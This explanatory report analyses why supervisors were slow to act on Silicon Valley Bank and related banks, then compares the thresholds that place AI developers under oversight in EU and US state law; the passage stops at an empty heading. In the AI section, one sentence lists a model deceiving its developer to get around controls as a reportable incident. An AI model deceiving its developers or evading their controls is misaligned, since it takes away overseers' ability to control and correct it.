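US law contains one scheme designed to limit supervisors' discretion over this decision. Between 1980 and 1990, more than 1,000 savings institutions failed and more than 1,300 banks failed or needed help from the FDIC. Congress responded in 1991 by adding two sections to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 38 on capital and section 39 on other standards of safety and soundness. Congress wanted both to correct weaknesses in how regulators had overseen banks during the crisis, according to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*.

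Section 38, known as prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories by capital, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised, and requires regulators to take more severe action as a bank falls into lower categories. A regulator can order an undercapitalised bank to improve its management, for instance by dismissing directors. When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the authority that chartered it can close it. The scheme is meant to stop regulators from delaying action in the hope of a recovery while losses to the insurance fund grow.

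Prompt corrective action did not bind SVB because its reported capital was strong. A bank generally counts as undercapitalised only when its main capital ratio falls below 4.5%, and the holding company's ratio, which left out the losses on its bonds, was 12%. If a bank with a 12% ratio lost 89% of that capital, which is the proportion SVB's held-to-maturity losses had reached, it would have

12% × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 1.3%

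left. The comparison is approximate, since the 12% belongs to the holding company and the 89% to the bank, and tax relief would have softened the loss. But it shows how different SVB looked depending on whether anyone counted the bonds at market prices.

Capital falls when a bank records a loss, and SVB recorded its first large loss on bonds on 8 March 2023, two days before it closed. Even that loss would have left its capital ratio above 10%. Supervisors could not have intervened in time under a scheme triggered by recorded capital, however faithfully they applied it.

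### The case for triggers other than capital

GAO has argued for more than thirty years that regulators should have to act on signs of trouble other than low capital. It examined 72 cases for testimony in 1991 and judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision*. Banks with capital difficulties were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. This does not prove the measures caused the improvement, because regulators may have treated different kinds of banks differently. GAO proposed a "tripwire" system that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices, but the only mandatory scheme Congress created relied on capital.

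GAO reported in 2011 that more than 300 insured institutions had failed in the crisis that began in 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion. That year it also recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital. The regulators formed a working group and raised the scheme's capital ratios, but they did not add other triggers. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of adding them.

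GAO returned to the proposal in March 2024 and asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers. It suggested interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management as possible indicators, because these can worsen long before a bank's capital does. Acting on them would give the bank time to recover and limit the cost to the insurance fund if it failed.

GAO's figures show that a simple indicator, uninsured deposits as a share of total assets, would have picked out both SVB and Signature. Between 2018 and 2022, that share ranged from 70% to 80% at SVB and from 63% to 82% at Signature, while the median among 19 peers was between 31% and 41%. A 60% trigger would have flagged both banks in 2018. But a threshold is easy to choose after the failures, and the median does not show how many sound peers would also have crossed it.

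#### False alarms

Bank failures are rare, so even an accurate trigger will mostly flag banks that would have survived. Suppose there are 100 large banks and two will fail within two years. A trigger that catches both, but also fires for one in ten of the sound banks, will flag about 12 banks, about ten of them false alarms. A trigger based on bond losses alone would have raised even more false alarms in 2022, because rising interest rates had caused such losses across the industry.

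The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger requires. A compulsory examination of ten sound banks takes some staff time, but a public order to the same banks could frighten their depositors and start the runs it was meant to prevent. This favors attaching mild steps to early triggers and requiring stronger ones only when several indicators show trouble at once, as uninsured deposits and bond losses did at SVB.

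#### Rigidity and the wrong indicators

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that their procedures deliberately left room for judgement and that more specific criteria could limit examiners when new risks emerged. FDIC officials thought triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would cost little. But they warned that indicators drawn from past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see some triggers as restrictions on lending.

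The warning about past crises has merit. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, favoured a ratio based on nonperforming assets, mainly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, as an early warning. That ratio would suit a crisis caused by bad loans, but SVB owned mostly government-backed bonds that were still paying interest, so it would probably have shown nothing wrong.

GAO draws on a report by the Bank for International Settlements to answer the objection about judgement. Rules can set a minimum level of action, and supervisors can use their discretion to go further when a risk falls outside the rules. This seems right for SVB, whose supervisors had enough discretion to act earlier. But a rule does not help if a bank can influence the indicator that triggers it. SVB changed the assumptions in its models when they gave unwelcome results, so a trigger based on reported balances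 would be safer than one based on the bank's estimates.

#### Time as a trigger

Under a simpler FDIC rule, in place since August 2023, examiners must consider an enforcement action when a serious finding remains uncorrected, or recurs, at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decides against one must justify the decision in writing to regional managers. FDIC officials told GAO that they would go further and tell examiners to expect to escalate in these cases.

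The FDIC criticised Signature's liquidity planning in 2018, so the rule would have worked as intended and made examiners consider enforcement in 2019, four years before the bank failed. It is less clear what they would have decided. The FDIC cut Signature's liquidity rating to 3 in the 2019 cycle, but it kept the overall rating at 2 and took no enforcement action until the day before the bank closed.

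At SVB, the same rule would have drawn attention to a different problem, because the bank's oldest open finding, from June 2019, concerned technology. An annual review would have required supervisors to consider an MOU in 2020 and made it harder to drop one in 2021, but it would not have covered the liquidity findings of November 2021 until about November 2022. A time limit measures how slowly a bank is fixing its problems, whatever they are, so supervisors also need triggers based on the bank's financial condition.

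### GAO's recommendations and their status

In its March 2024 report, GAO also recommended that the Federal Reserve write clearer procedures, with measurable criteria, for moving from findings to enforcement. Some examiners who had worked on SVB told GAO the existing procedures were clear, but a few wanted more detail, for example on what to do when a bank has fixed only part of a problem.

GAO's second 2024 report under the main title *Bank Supervision*, published in November after interviews with 109 examiners, covered two powers that the Federal Reserve had not fully used. One was Section 39, which lets regulators set standards for how banks are run and require a plan from any bank that falls short. If the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator must issue an order. Unlike the other federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve had no regulation or enforceable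 guidelines on governance and risk management under this section. GAO thought this might have delayed stronger action against SVB.

Section 39 would have suited the governance weaknesses that examiners found in May 2022, since a bank that fails to carry out its plan faces an order even if its overall rating has not fallen to 4. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had never used the section to escalate, partly because it does not cover holding companies. That mattered less at SVB, where the bank held nearly all of the group's assets. The other difficulty is that regulators can choose whether to ask for a plan, because Congress relaxed the section in 1994. FDIC officials told GAO that they had used the section three times since January 2018.

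The second power comes from section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large firms, based on liquidity and other forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. It maintains that other regulations already do most of what the section was meant to do.

All four recommendations were still open when GAO last updated them.

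| Recommendation | Addressed to | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Consider requiring triggers other than capital | Congress | No action by February 2026 |
| Write clear, measurable criteria for escalation | Federal Reserve | Staff still evaluating the procedures in August 2026, after training examiners in 2025 to write better findings |
| Decide whether to issue enforceable governance standards | Federal Reserve | Assessing options in May 2025, after the FDIC withdrew its own proposal |
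| Finish the early-intervention rule | Federal Reserve | Still considering how to proceed in March 2026 |

The FDIC has moved faster on the advice it received. By February 2026 it had built a system for tracking its lesser findings and adopted procedures to stop managers from changing examiners' conclusions without consulting the examiners. But it rejected GAO's suggestion to rotate the officials who manage large banks' cases to other banks after a few years.

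## Finding out why supervisors were slow

In every official account of SVB, supervisors had most of the relevant facts but acted on them late. The accounts disagree about why. In April 2023 Michael Barr's review blamed much of the delay on the rule changes of 2018 and 2019 and on a softer line from the Federal Reserve's leaders. In 2026 Starling, the consultancy working for the Federal Reserve under Michelle Bowman, blamed it on a much older habit of caution among the staff. Barr's explanation implies that the Federal Reserve should change its rules and the signals its leaders send, while Starling's implies that it should change how staff make decisions, whatever the rules are.

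### Barr's explanation

In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve review, Barr first blamed the bank's managers, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". He then turned to his own staff and gave two reasons why they had been slow.

One reason was that tailored rules kept SVB out of the large-bank portfolio for about three years and then gave it long transition periods. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* links this directly to the later delay. The new team inherited a firm that large-bank specialists had never examined, so it "needed considerable time to make its initial assessments".

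The other reason was a change of attitude among leaders. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion, and to show due process before acting. No written policy required this, but staff had picked it up from internal discussions and their leaders' behavior. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the anonymous banking lawyer behind bankregblog, calls these conclusions the review's most interesting and also its "most nebulous", which is fair, because a change of attitude leaves little written evidence.

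Supervisors dropped a memorandum on technology in early 2021 because, staff said, they felt policymakers would not pursue it. This is the strongest evidence for a change of attitude. The fall in examination hours from 2017 to 2019 also suggests one.

But Barr's team worked quickly and relied heavily on colleagues' memories. After a public failure, it was more comfortable for those colleagues to say that leadership had discouraged them than to admit they had hesitated. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, described the review as essentially a self-assessment and gave more weight to the inspector general's report because the inspector general's staff had more time and distance. Barr also had a stake in the findings, because he had led supervision since July 2022 and the review covered his first eight months in the post as well as his predecessor's policies.

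### Starling's explanation

Bowman began asking for an outside review in June 2023. That October she argued that the Federal Reserve should have one before it changed any rules, because its internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She got one after becoming vice chair for supervision in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the project as a comprehensive review of that year's failures with a particular focus on SVB. It faults the Fed's own 2023 review for being written internally, in a hurry and with a limited scope, and invites anyone with information to write in or ask for a meeting.

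According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling set out to establish whether supervisors had identified SVB's vulnerabilities in advance, why they delayed, and whether their inaction contributed to the failure. Its first findings, which Bowman presented in London on 18 September 2026, rest largely on old material. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The main new work was Charles River Associates' analysis of social media, which found that 96% of the online discussion of the run came after SVB's failure had become inevitable.

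*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) is the fullest press account of the findings. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses as early as March 2022. It attributed their inaction to a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. Uncertainty about who had the authority to decide made this worse. Bowman said that neither the tailoring mandate nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision who had overseen tailoring, had caused the delays.

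According to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*, the review's evidence includes an April 2022 projection from SVB's improved liquidity framework that the bank would be $35 billion short of funds in a 30-day stress. That is about twice the shortfall SVB calculated that August, and the projection came three months before the holding company began to fail its own tests. If examiners saw it at the time, it would be damaging evidence against them, because in May they gave the bank seven more months to fix one of its urgent liquidity findings. If SVB did not share it, the projection is stronger evidence of the bank's failings than of its supervisors'.

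In September, Bowman dated the supervisors' knowledge to March 2022, but in Bangkok in October she said they knew at least nine months before the failure, which means by June 2022. The words "should have known" may explain the difference. The later date is easier to defend, because in June the Board's surveillance staff named SVB among the firms with the largest unrealised losses, while in March the losses had barely begun.

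### The firm's independence

Democratic senators objected to the review before it produced anything. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Bowman after the Wall Street Journal reported that she had hired a consultant. In their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, they pointed out that the earlier reviews had blamed weaker rules. The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, reported that they also reminded Bowman that she had voted for the tailoring rule. It also reported that Starling's advisers included Gary Cohn, who directed the National Economic Council in the first Trump administration.

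Warren cited Starling's connections to Quarles when she called for an independent investigation of the decision to hire the firm. In July, a letter to Michael Horowitz, the Federal Reserve's inspector general, raised the question of waste. It cited the reviews that already existed and reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

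The Federal Reserve has publicly called Starling "an external, independent firm" and said the review is meant to find shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame. Starling's Stephen Scott told a reporter that he was concerned with "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Neither reply addresses the link to Quarles, which matters because one of the review's main findings clears him.

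Warren called the September findings "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". The Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the findings, and Starling's co-founder Erich Hoefer said that the firm could not share it without its client's permission. Some outside experts had seen the full report early. In October, Warren asked who had authorised their access and how the Federal Reserve had chosen the experts (Hill, 2026, *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*).

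Neither Starling's link to Quarles nor Barr's dislike of tailoring makes either of them wrong, but outsiders can check more of Barr's work. He published the ratings letters, examination reports and internal presentations he relied on, and his critics have used them against him. Readers of the September findings had no interviews or documents to test, so the findings deserve less weight as evidence than the 2023 record, even where they are plausible.

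### How far the explanations conflict

A simple model of an examiner's choice shows how close the two accounts are. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a probability p that a bank's weakness is serious. Acting against a sound bank costs the examiner a, in complaints, appeals and a damaged reputation. Waiting while a bank fails costs the examiner b. Acting is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

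p > a / (a + b)

If a wrong action is as bad as a wrong delay, the examiner should act when the probability that action is needed reaches 50%. If a wrong action is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, to 90%.

The threshold then determines how long the examiner waits. For example, if an examiner starts with a 20% suspicion and each month's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, the suspicion reaches 50% after about three and a half months, 75% after about six and 90% after about nine. The numbers are invented, but they show how a cautious examiner can be slow without missing any evidence.

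Barr argued that the Federal Reserve's leaders made the consequences of a wrong action worse for supervisors after 2018. Starling argued that those consequences had been serious for much longer, and that examiners rarely faced serious consequences for waiting. Under either explanation, we would expect supervisors to delay as they did in autumn 2021, when they put off the downgrades to collect more support. Barr also proposed a similar remedy, writing in 2023 that the Federal Reserve needed a culture that let supervisors act in the face of uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023) reported that his review pointed to underlying cultural problems. The review cited older findings that the Federal Reserve's supervisors avoided risk and delayed decisions while they looked for consensus.

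The disagreement is therefore about when supervisors became cautious and who caused it. Bowman's main argument on this point is that Quarles stepped down in October 2021, well before SVB's weaknesses became most apparent in 2022. That is a good reason to doubt that he personally blocked action in 2022, but it does little to rebut Barr, whose evidence comes mostly from earlier: the higher threshold of 2018, the shrinking examination hours, and the memorandum dropped in early 2021 while Quarles was in office. Supervisors could also have stayed cautious out of habit after he left.

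Starting from March 2022 has a similar effect. Starling asked why supervisors were slow once the weaknesses were visible, and by then SVB had been in the large-bank portfolio for a year. Tailoring could hardly explain that part of the delay, but it could explain why the specialists arrived so late that they were reversing their colleagues' ratings in 2021 instead of issuing their own in 2019. Both findings can be true if tailoring delayed the start of intensive supervision and caution delayed its results.

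Barr's time in office somewhat supports Starling's view. He wanted tougher supervision and took over as vice chair in July 2022, filling a post that had been vacant since Quarles left. Supervisors issued the downgrades the following month, although staff had prepared them before he arrived. The memorandum of understanding announced with them was still a draft nearly seven months later. If discouragement from the top had been the main obstacle, Barr's arrival should have sped up the memorandum, unless staff needed longer than that to believe in the change.

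### Two banks outside the Federal Reserve's system

Signature Bank and First Republic Bank offer a comparison because their main federal supervisor was the FDIC, so the Federal Reserve's portfolios and its staff's beliefs about Quarles did not directly affect them. The SVB figures below come from GAO and the Federal Reserve, and those for the other two banks come from the FDIC and the banks' accounts.

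| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal supervisor | Federal Reserve | FDIC | FDIC |
| Assets, end of 2019 | $70bn | $50.6bn | $116bn |
| Assets, end of 2021 | $209bn | $118.4bn | $181bn |
| Growth over the two years | 198% | 134% | 56% |
| Uninsured share of deposits, end of 2022 | 94% | about 90% | about two-thirds |
| Overall rating before the runs | 3 | 2 | Satisfactory |
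| Closed | 10 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 1 May 2023 |

#### Signature

Signature lent mainly to property investors and private-equity funds, and it had taken in large deposits from digital-asset companies. Customers withdrew about a fifth of its deposits on 10 March 2023, within hours of SVB's closure.

The FDIC's account of how it supervised Signature Bank resembles the story of SVB. Signature's managers did not always heed examiners' concerns and were slow to correct weaknesses, but the FDIC kept the bank's overall rating at satisfactory. It lowered the bank's ratings on 11 March, the day before New York's regulator closed it. The FDIC concluded that it could have escalated its concerns sooner and finished its examination work faster.

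It also cited understaffing, which neither side in the dispute about SVB emphasises. Since 2020 an average of about 40% of the posts for examining large banks in the FDIC's New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners postponed some reviews of Signature and never carried out others, and they had not completed the 2022 examination when the bank failed. Understaffing can make ratings late, just as reluctance to confront a bank can. It cannot explain everything, since the FDIC had criticised Signature's liquidity planning in 2018, before the worst of the vacancies.

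#### First Republic

First Republic made large mortgages at low fixed rates to wealthy households and relied on the same customers for deposits. It survived the weekend when SVB and Signature closed but failed seven weeks later, after depositors had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter of 2023. JPMorgan Chase bought most of it.

In its September 2023 review, the FDIC blamed First Republic's failure on a loss of confidence that spread from the other bank failures, and said that rapid growth, uninsured deposits and interest-rate risk had left the bank exposed. Earlier action on those weaknesses would have made First Republic more resilient, but the FDIC was unsure whether it would have prevented the failure. The FDIC's inspector general was more critical, finding that examiners had missed opportunities to act earlier and to lower some of the bank's component ratings.

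First Republic's examiners mostly regarded it as a well-run bank whose borrowers were repaying their loans, and they did not treat slow, predictable damage from rising rates as a reason to lower its rating. This doesn't fit the view that supervisors lacked the courage to act on a problem they knew was serious. The San Francisco Fed's examiners made the same misjudgement about SVB's exposure to interest rates, which they rated satisfactory until the end.

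#### What the comparison can establish

Both banks weaken the claim that the Federal Reserve's portfolio boundary was a necessary cause of slow supervision. The enhanced prudential standards were also less relevant to these banks, because they apply to holding companies and neither bank had one.

Signature and First Republic are evidence against the portfolio boundary as a general explanation, but they are weak evidence on whether a change of stance slowed examiners, because such a change could have slowed them at both agencies. The 2018 law freed both banks from running their own annual stress tests. The FDIC's leaders in those years were also keen to reduce burdens, and in 2018 the federal bank regulators jointly told examiners not to criticise banks for departing from supervisory guidance.

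Silvergate is a better test of the boundary between supervisory teams within the Federal Reserve. It was also supervised from San Francisco, and the inspector general found that its handover at the $10 billion line, which tailoring had not moved, was too slow as well. Handovers between teams seem to go badly at the Federal Reserve wherever the boundary lies. This suggests that moving the large-bank threshold back to $50 billion would have given SVB an earlier handover but not a smoother one.

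### Records that could settle the question

The Federal Reserve has data that would distinguish between the explanations much better than more interviews would. For each serious weakness, it has the dates when examiners first proposed a downgrade or enforcement action and when they issued it. Researchers could compare the time between those dates before and after July 2018 at banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which tailoring moved to a lighter programme, and at banks with $10 billion to $50 billion, which stayed in the same programme.

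Suppose, for illustration, that after 2018 the average interval rose from nine months to 11 for the smaller banks and from eight months to 15 for the larger ones. The two-month increase shared by both groups would reflect a general change of stance, and the larger banks' further five months would reflect the portfolio change. Long-standing caution could account for at most the eight or nine months that supervisors needed before 2018, since some of that time is ordinary investigation.

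The calculation would be rough, because the United States has only a few banks of that size and serious cases are rare. But a large effect would still be visible, and if nothing changed after 2018, Barr's argument would be seriously weakened. GAO has complained about slow escalation since 1991, so the problem probably did not start with tailoring, but those complaints do not show whether tailoring made it worse.

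The record of the 2021 memorandum could also help by showing whether anyone told the staff that policymakers would not pursue it. Emails showing that a senior official had discouraged the proposal would support Barr's account. If nobody senior had expressed a view, the staff would have censored themselves, which is closer to Starling's account. The proposal also had a real legal weakness, so the emails might instead show that the lawyers thought the argument for it was not strong enough.

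Starling could strengthen its case by publishing how many people it interviewed, how it chose them and what share brought up fear of being wrong unprompted. Staff who worked at the Federal Reserve before 2018 would be the most useful people to interview, since they could say whether the fear was new.

### Repairs and their status

Most proposed remedies follow from one diagnosis or the other.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Status |
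|---|---|---|
| A growing bank fell between two teams | Joint examinations and a plan for each move between portfolios | Inspector general's recommendations still open in September 2025 |
| Examiners waited for certainty | Monthly reports to senior supervisors on undecided matters | Announced as a requirement in September 2026 |
| Nobody clearly owned the decision | Named decision-makers, and one leader for each of five regions | Announced in October 2026, with interviews for the posts planned for early 2027 |
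| Examiners spent time on minor matters | Operating principles that put material financial risks first | Published in October 2025 |

Bowman has not proposed reversing tailoring, which she defends as a way to focus attention on the most material risks. The reforms adopted since 2025 are therefore closer to Starling's diagnosis than to Barr's, although several predate Starling's report.

#### Monthly reports

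Under the new requirement, each examination team writes to the leaders of supervision every month about any matter on which examiners were unsure whether to act. This makes it easier to raise a doubt, since an examiner no longer has to insist on a downgrade to do so. SVB's examiners could have listed the bank's management rating every month from October 2021 until August 2022.

The reports would have done less about SVB's other problems. Examiners mistakenly thought its exposure to interest rates was satisfactory in 2021, so they would have had no doubts about it to report. Board staff also took part in the meetings that postponed the 2021 downgrades, so people in Washington already knew about the hesitation. The reports will speed up decisions only if the person who receives them has to answer, preferably by a fixed date.

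#### A clear owner for each decision

The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that Bowman said in Bangkok that long-standing uncertainty about "who has authority to act" on a risk had impeded timely decisions. SVB's draft memorandum, which needed the agreement of four groups, supports her claim. A single leader for a region could end the exchanges between a Reserve Bank and Washington if the Board actually gives up its right to approve each step.

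That leader could not make decisions for California's regulator, which had its own powers over SVB. DFPI (2023), the state regulator's review of its own work, conceded that regulators had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Joint action with a state will still need approval from both regulators, though the Federal Reserve could set a date after which it acts alone.

#### A higher bar for findings

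Some of the other reforms may slow supervisors down. A dedicated review of SVB's bonds in early 2022 would have fitted the operating principles well. But requiring examiners to show that a weakness is material before writing it up raises the burden of proof, which Barr's interviewees said had slowed them down. The liquidity findings of November 2021 concerned a stress test and a contingency plan at a bank that had plenty of cash, so SVB's managers could have argued that neither weakness was material.

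Senators have made a cruder version of this criticism. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, they accused Bowman of limiting examiners' tools while cutting her division's staff by 30%. When Bowman announced the cut in October 2025, she presented it as a way to reduce layers of management, according to Banking Dive, a trade publication. Fewer layers could help supervisors move faster from a finding to an order, but the change helps less if the people who leave are the ones who know how to draft an order.

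Two formal rule changes go in the same direction as the principles. In November 2025 the Board revised its ratings for large firms so that a holding company with a single Deficient-1 still counts as well managed. SVB's holding company had one, for governance, so under the new rule its own rating would not have brought restrictions in 2022, though the bank's rating of 3 for management would have. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have finalised their own standards for matters requiring attention (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). Under their October 2025 proposal, examiners could issue such a finding only for a breach of banking law or a practice that could reasonably be expected to do material harm to a bank's finances. An examiner at Signature in 2018 would have had to make that case while the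 bank was growing, profitable and rated satisfactory.

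## Choosing the signals that put an AI developer under closer oversight

Every large US bank reports its total assets each quarter, so its supervisors soon know when it has passed $100 billion. AI developers publish no comparable figure. Most lawmakers trying to identify the riskiest developers have used training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and some have added annual revenue. Both can stay the same while a developer's models become much more dangerous.

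AI developers can also change faster than SVB, which at its fastest doubled in size in about a year. By several estimates published in 2026, the length of the tasks that leading AI models can complete doubles about every four months.

### The triggers in law

The table compares four laws. The EU and California laws already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU details come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* and *Article 52*, on the European Commission's help site. The other details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

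| Law | Measure | Level | Who reports | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model's provider, to the European Commission | Two weeks after the model crosses the line, or after the provider knows that it will | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for that model |
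| California, SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500m in the previous calendar year | Nobody has to report crossing a line | Risk assessment published by the day of release; summary of internal-use risks every three months | A published safety framework that the developer must follow |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Large developer, to a new state office | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model; renewed every two years | Same as California |
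| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Large developer, to the state emergency agency | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model; renewed every year | Same as California from 2028, plus a yearly independent audit |

The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may itself designate the model as posing systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European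 Union, 2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the 10²⁵ threshold.

California calls a company a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

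Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* pointed out that a federal executive order has made legal challenges to such laws more likely but does not override them by itself.

None of the three states requires a developer to tell officials that a new model has crossed the compute line. New York and Illinois come closest by requiring a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it works on a frontier model. But the items the laws list for that statement are the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, so a regulator would know which developers to watch but not that their models had changed.

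All three states also require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are therefore a late signal for most dangers, much as recorded capital was at SVB.

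### Training compute

Training compute is an unusually early signal because developers plan it in advance. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act expects providers to know they will exceed the compute threshold before they finish a model, because training takes considerable planning. California and New York also cover developers that have begun a training run and intend to take it past 10²⁶ operations. A compute rule can give months of notice, whereas SVB's four-quarter average reached the legal threshold six months after its assets did.

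Compute is also fairly hard to misstate by much, since the number of chips and the length of the training run limit the possible total. But the developer does the counting, and outsiders can rarely check it. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold, as a bank can keep its assets just below a size threshold. The state laws make this harder by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) toward the same total as the original run.

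The link between training compute and harm is much weaker. Better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model with the same compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities using a fraction of the compute. After training, they can improve a model further by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once. Pinsent Masons cited the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that became widely known in early 2025 for building strong models cheaply.

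Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) anticipated part of this problem. It calls for the EU to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and to add benchmarks of capability. The Commission itself can change the threshold through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

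A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, most of those models would no longer be near the frontier, and a regulator that treated them all alike would have less staff time for the most advanced ones.

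The level of the threshold matters too. A developer whose largest training runs grow fourfold each year reaches the EU's threshold about 20 months before California's, which is ten times higher. That gap is comparable to the three years SVB gained when the Federal Reserve raised its threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion.

### Revenue

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply. Auditors and tax authorities check it, and half a billion dollars of sales is hard to hide. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the $500 million revenue threshold serves that purpose well.

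Revenue is a slow signal, though, because the states look at the previous calendar year. Suppose a developer's revenue grows tenfold each year. If its sales over a calendar year total $500 million, it is selling at a rate of about $1.28 billion a year by the end of December, and that rate passed $500 million about five months earlier. A developer that fell just short of $500 million would not be tested again for 12 months, and by then its sales rate could be almost $13 billion a year.

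Revenue also has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product on the market could train a model with serious offensive abilities and have no revenue. It would still have to report incidents and publish a basic report when it released the model, but it would not need a safety framework, internal-use summaries, a disclosure statement or an audit. The California Legislature acknowledged a version of this gap in the bill's findings, stating that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

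### Measured capability

Compute and revenue are only rough proxies, so a regulator might prefer to measure what models can do. The best-known general measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks of known length and estimates the length at which they succeed half the time.

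In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR changed its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The difference matters because a quantity that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold in a year, compared with roughly eightfold if it doubles every four months.

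#### Averaging a fast-moving measure

The four-quarter average that delayed SVB's stricter rules would work badly here. If a quantity doubles every four months, each quarterly reading is about 0.59 times the next one, so the average reaches a threshold T only when the latest reading is

4T / (1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.21) ≈ 1.85T

The quantity itself passed the threshold T about 3.6 months earlier. SVB was doubling in size every year, so its average would have crossed the threshold when the bank was only 1.27 times the threshold. If regulators also checked the average only at the end of each quarter, up to three more months could pass before anyone acted, and by then the quantity could be more than three times the threshold.

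Regulators could use the latest reading instead of an average. With quarterly checks, the measured quantity could then be at most about 1.7 times the threshold when they noticed. Averaging makes sense for a balance sheet, which can shrink again, but a model does not usually lose an ability it has shown. The main reason to repeat a capability test is therefore to reduce measurement error, and an evaluator can do that within days.

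#### Why task length is a poor stand-in for risk

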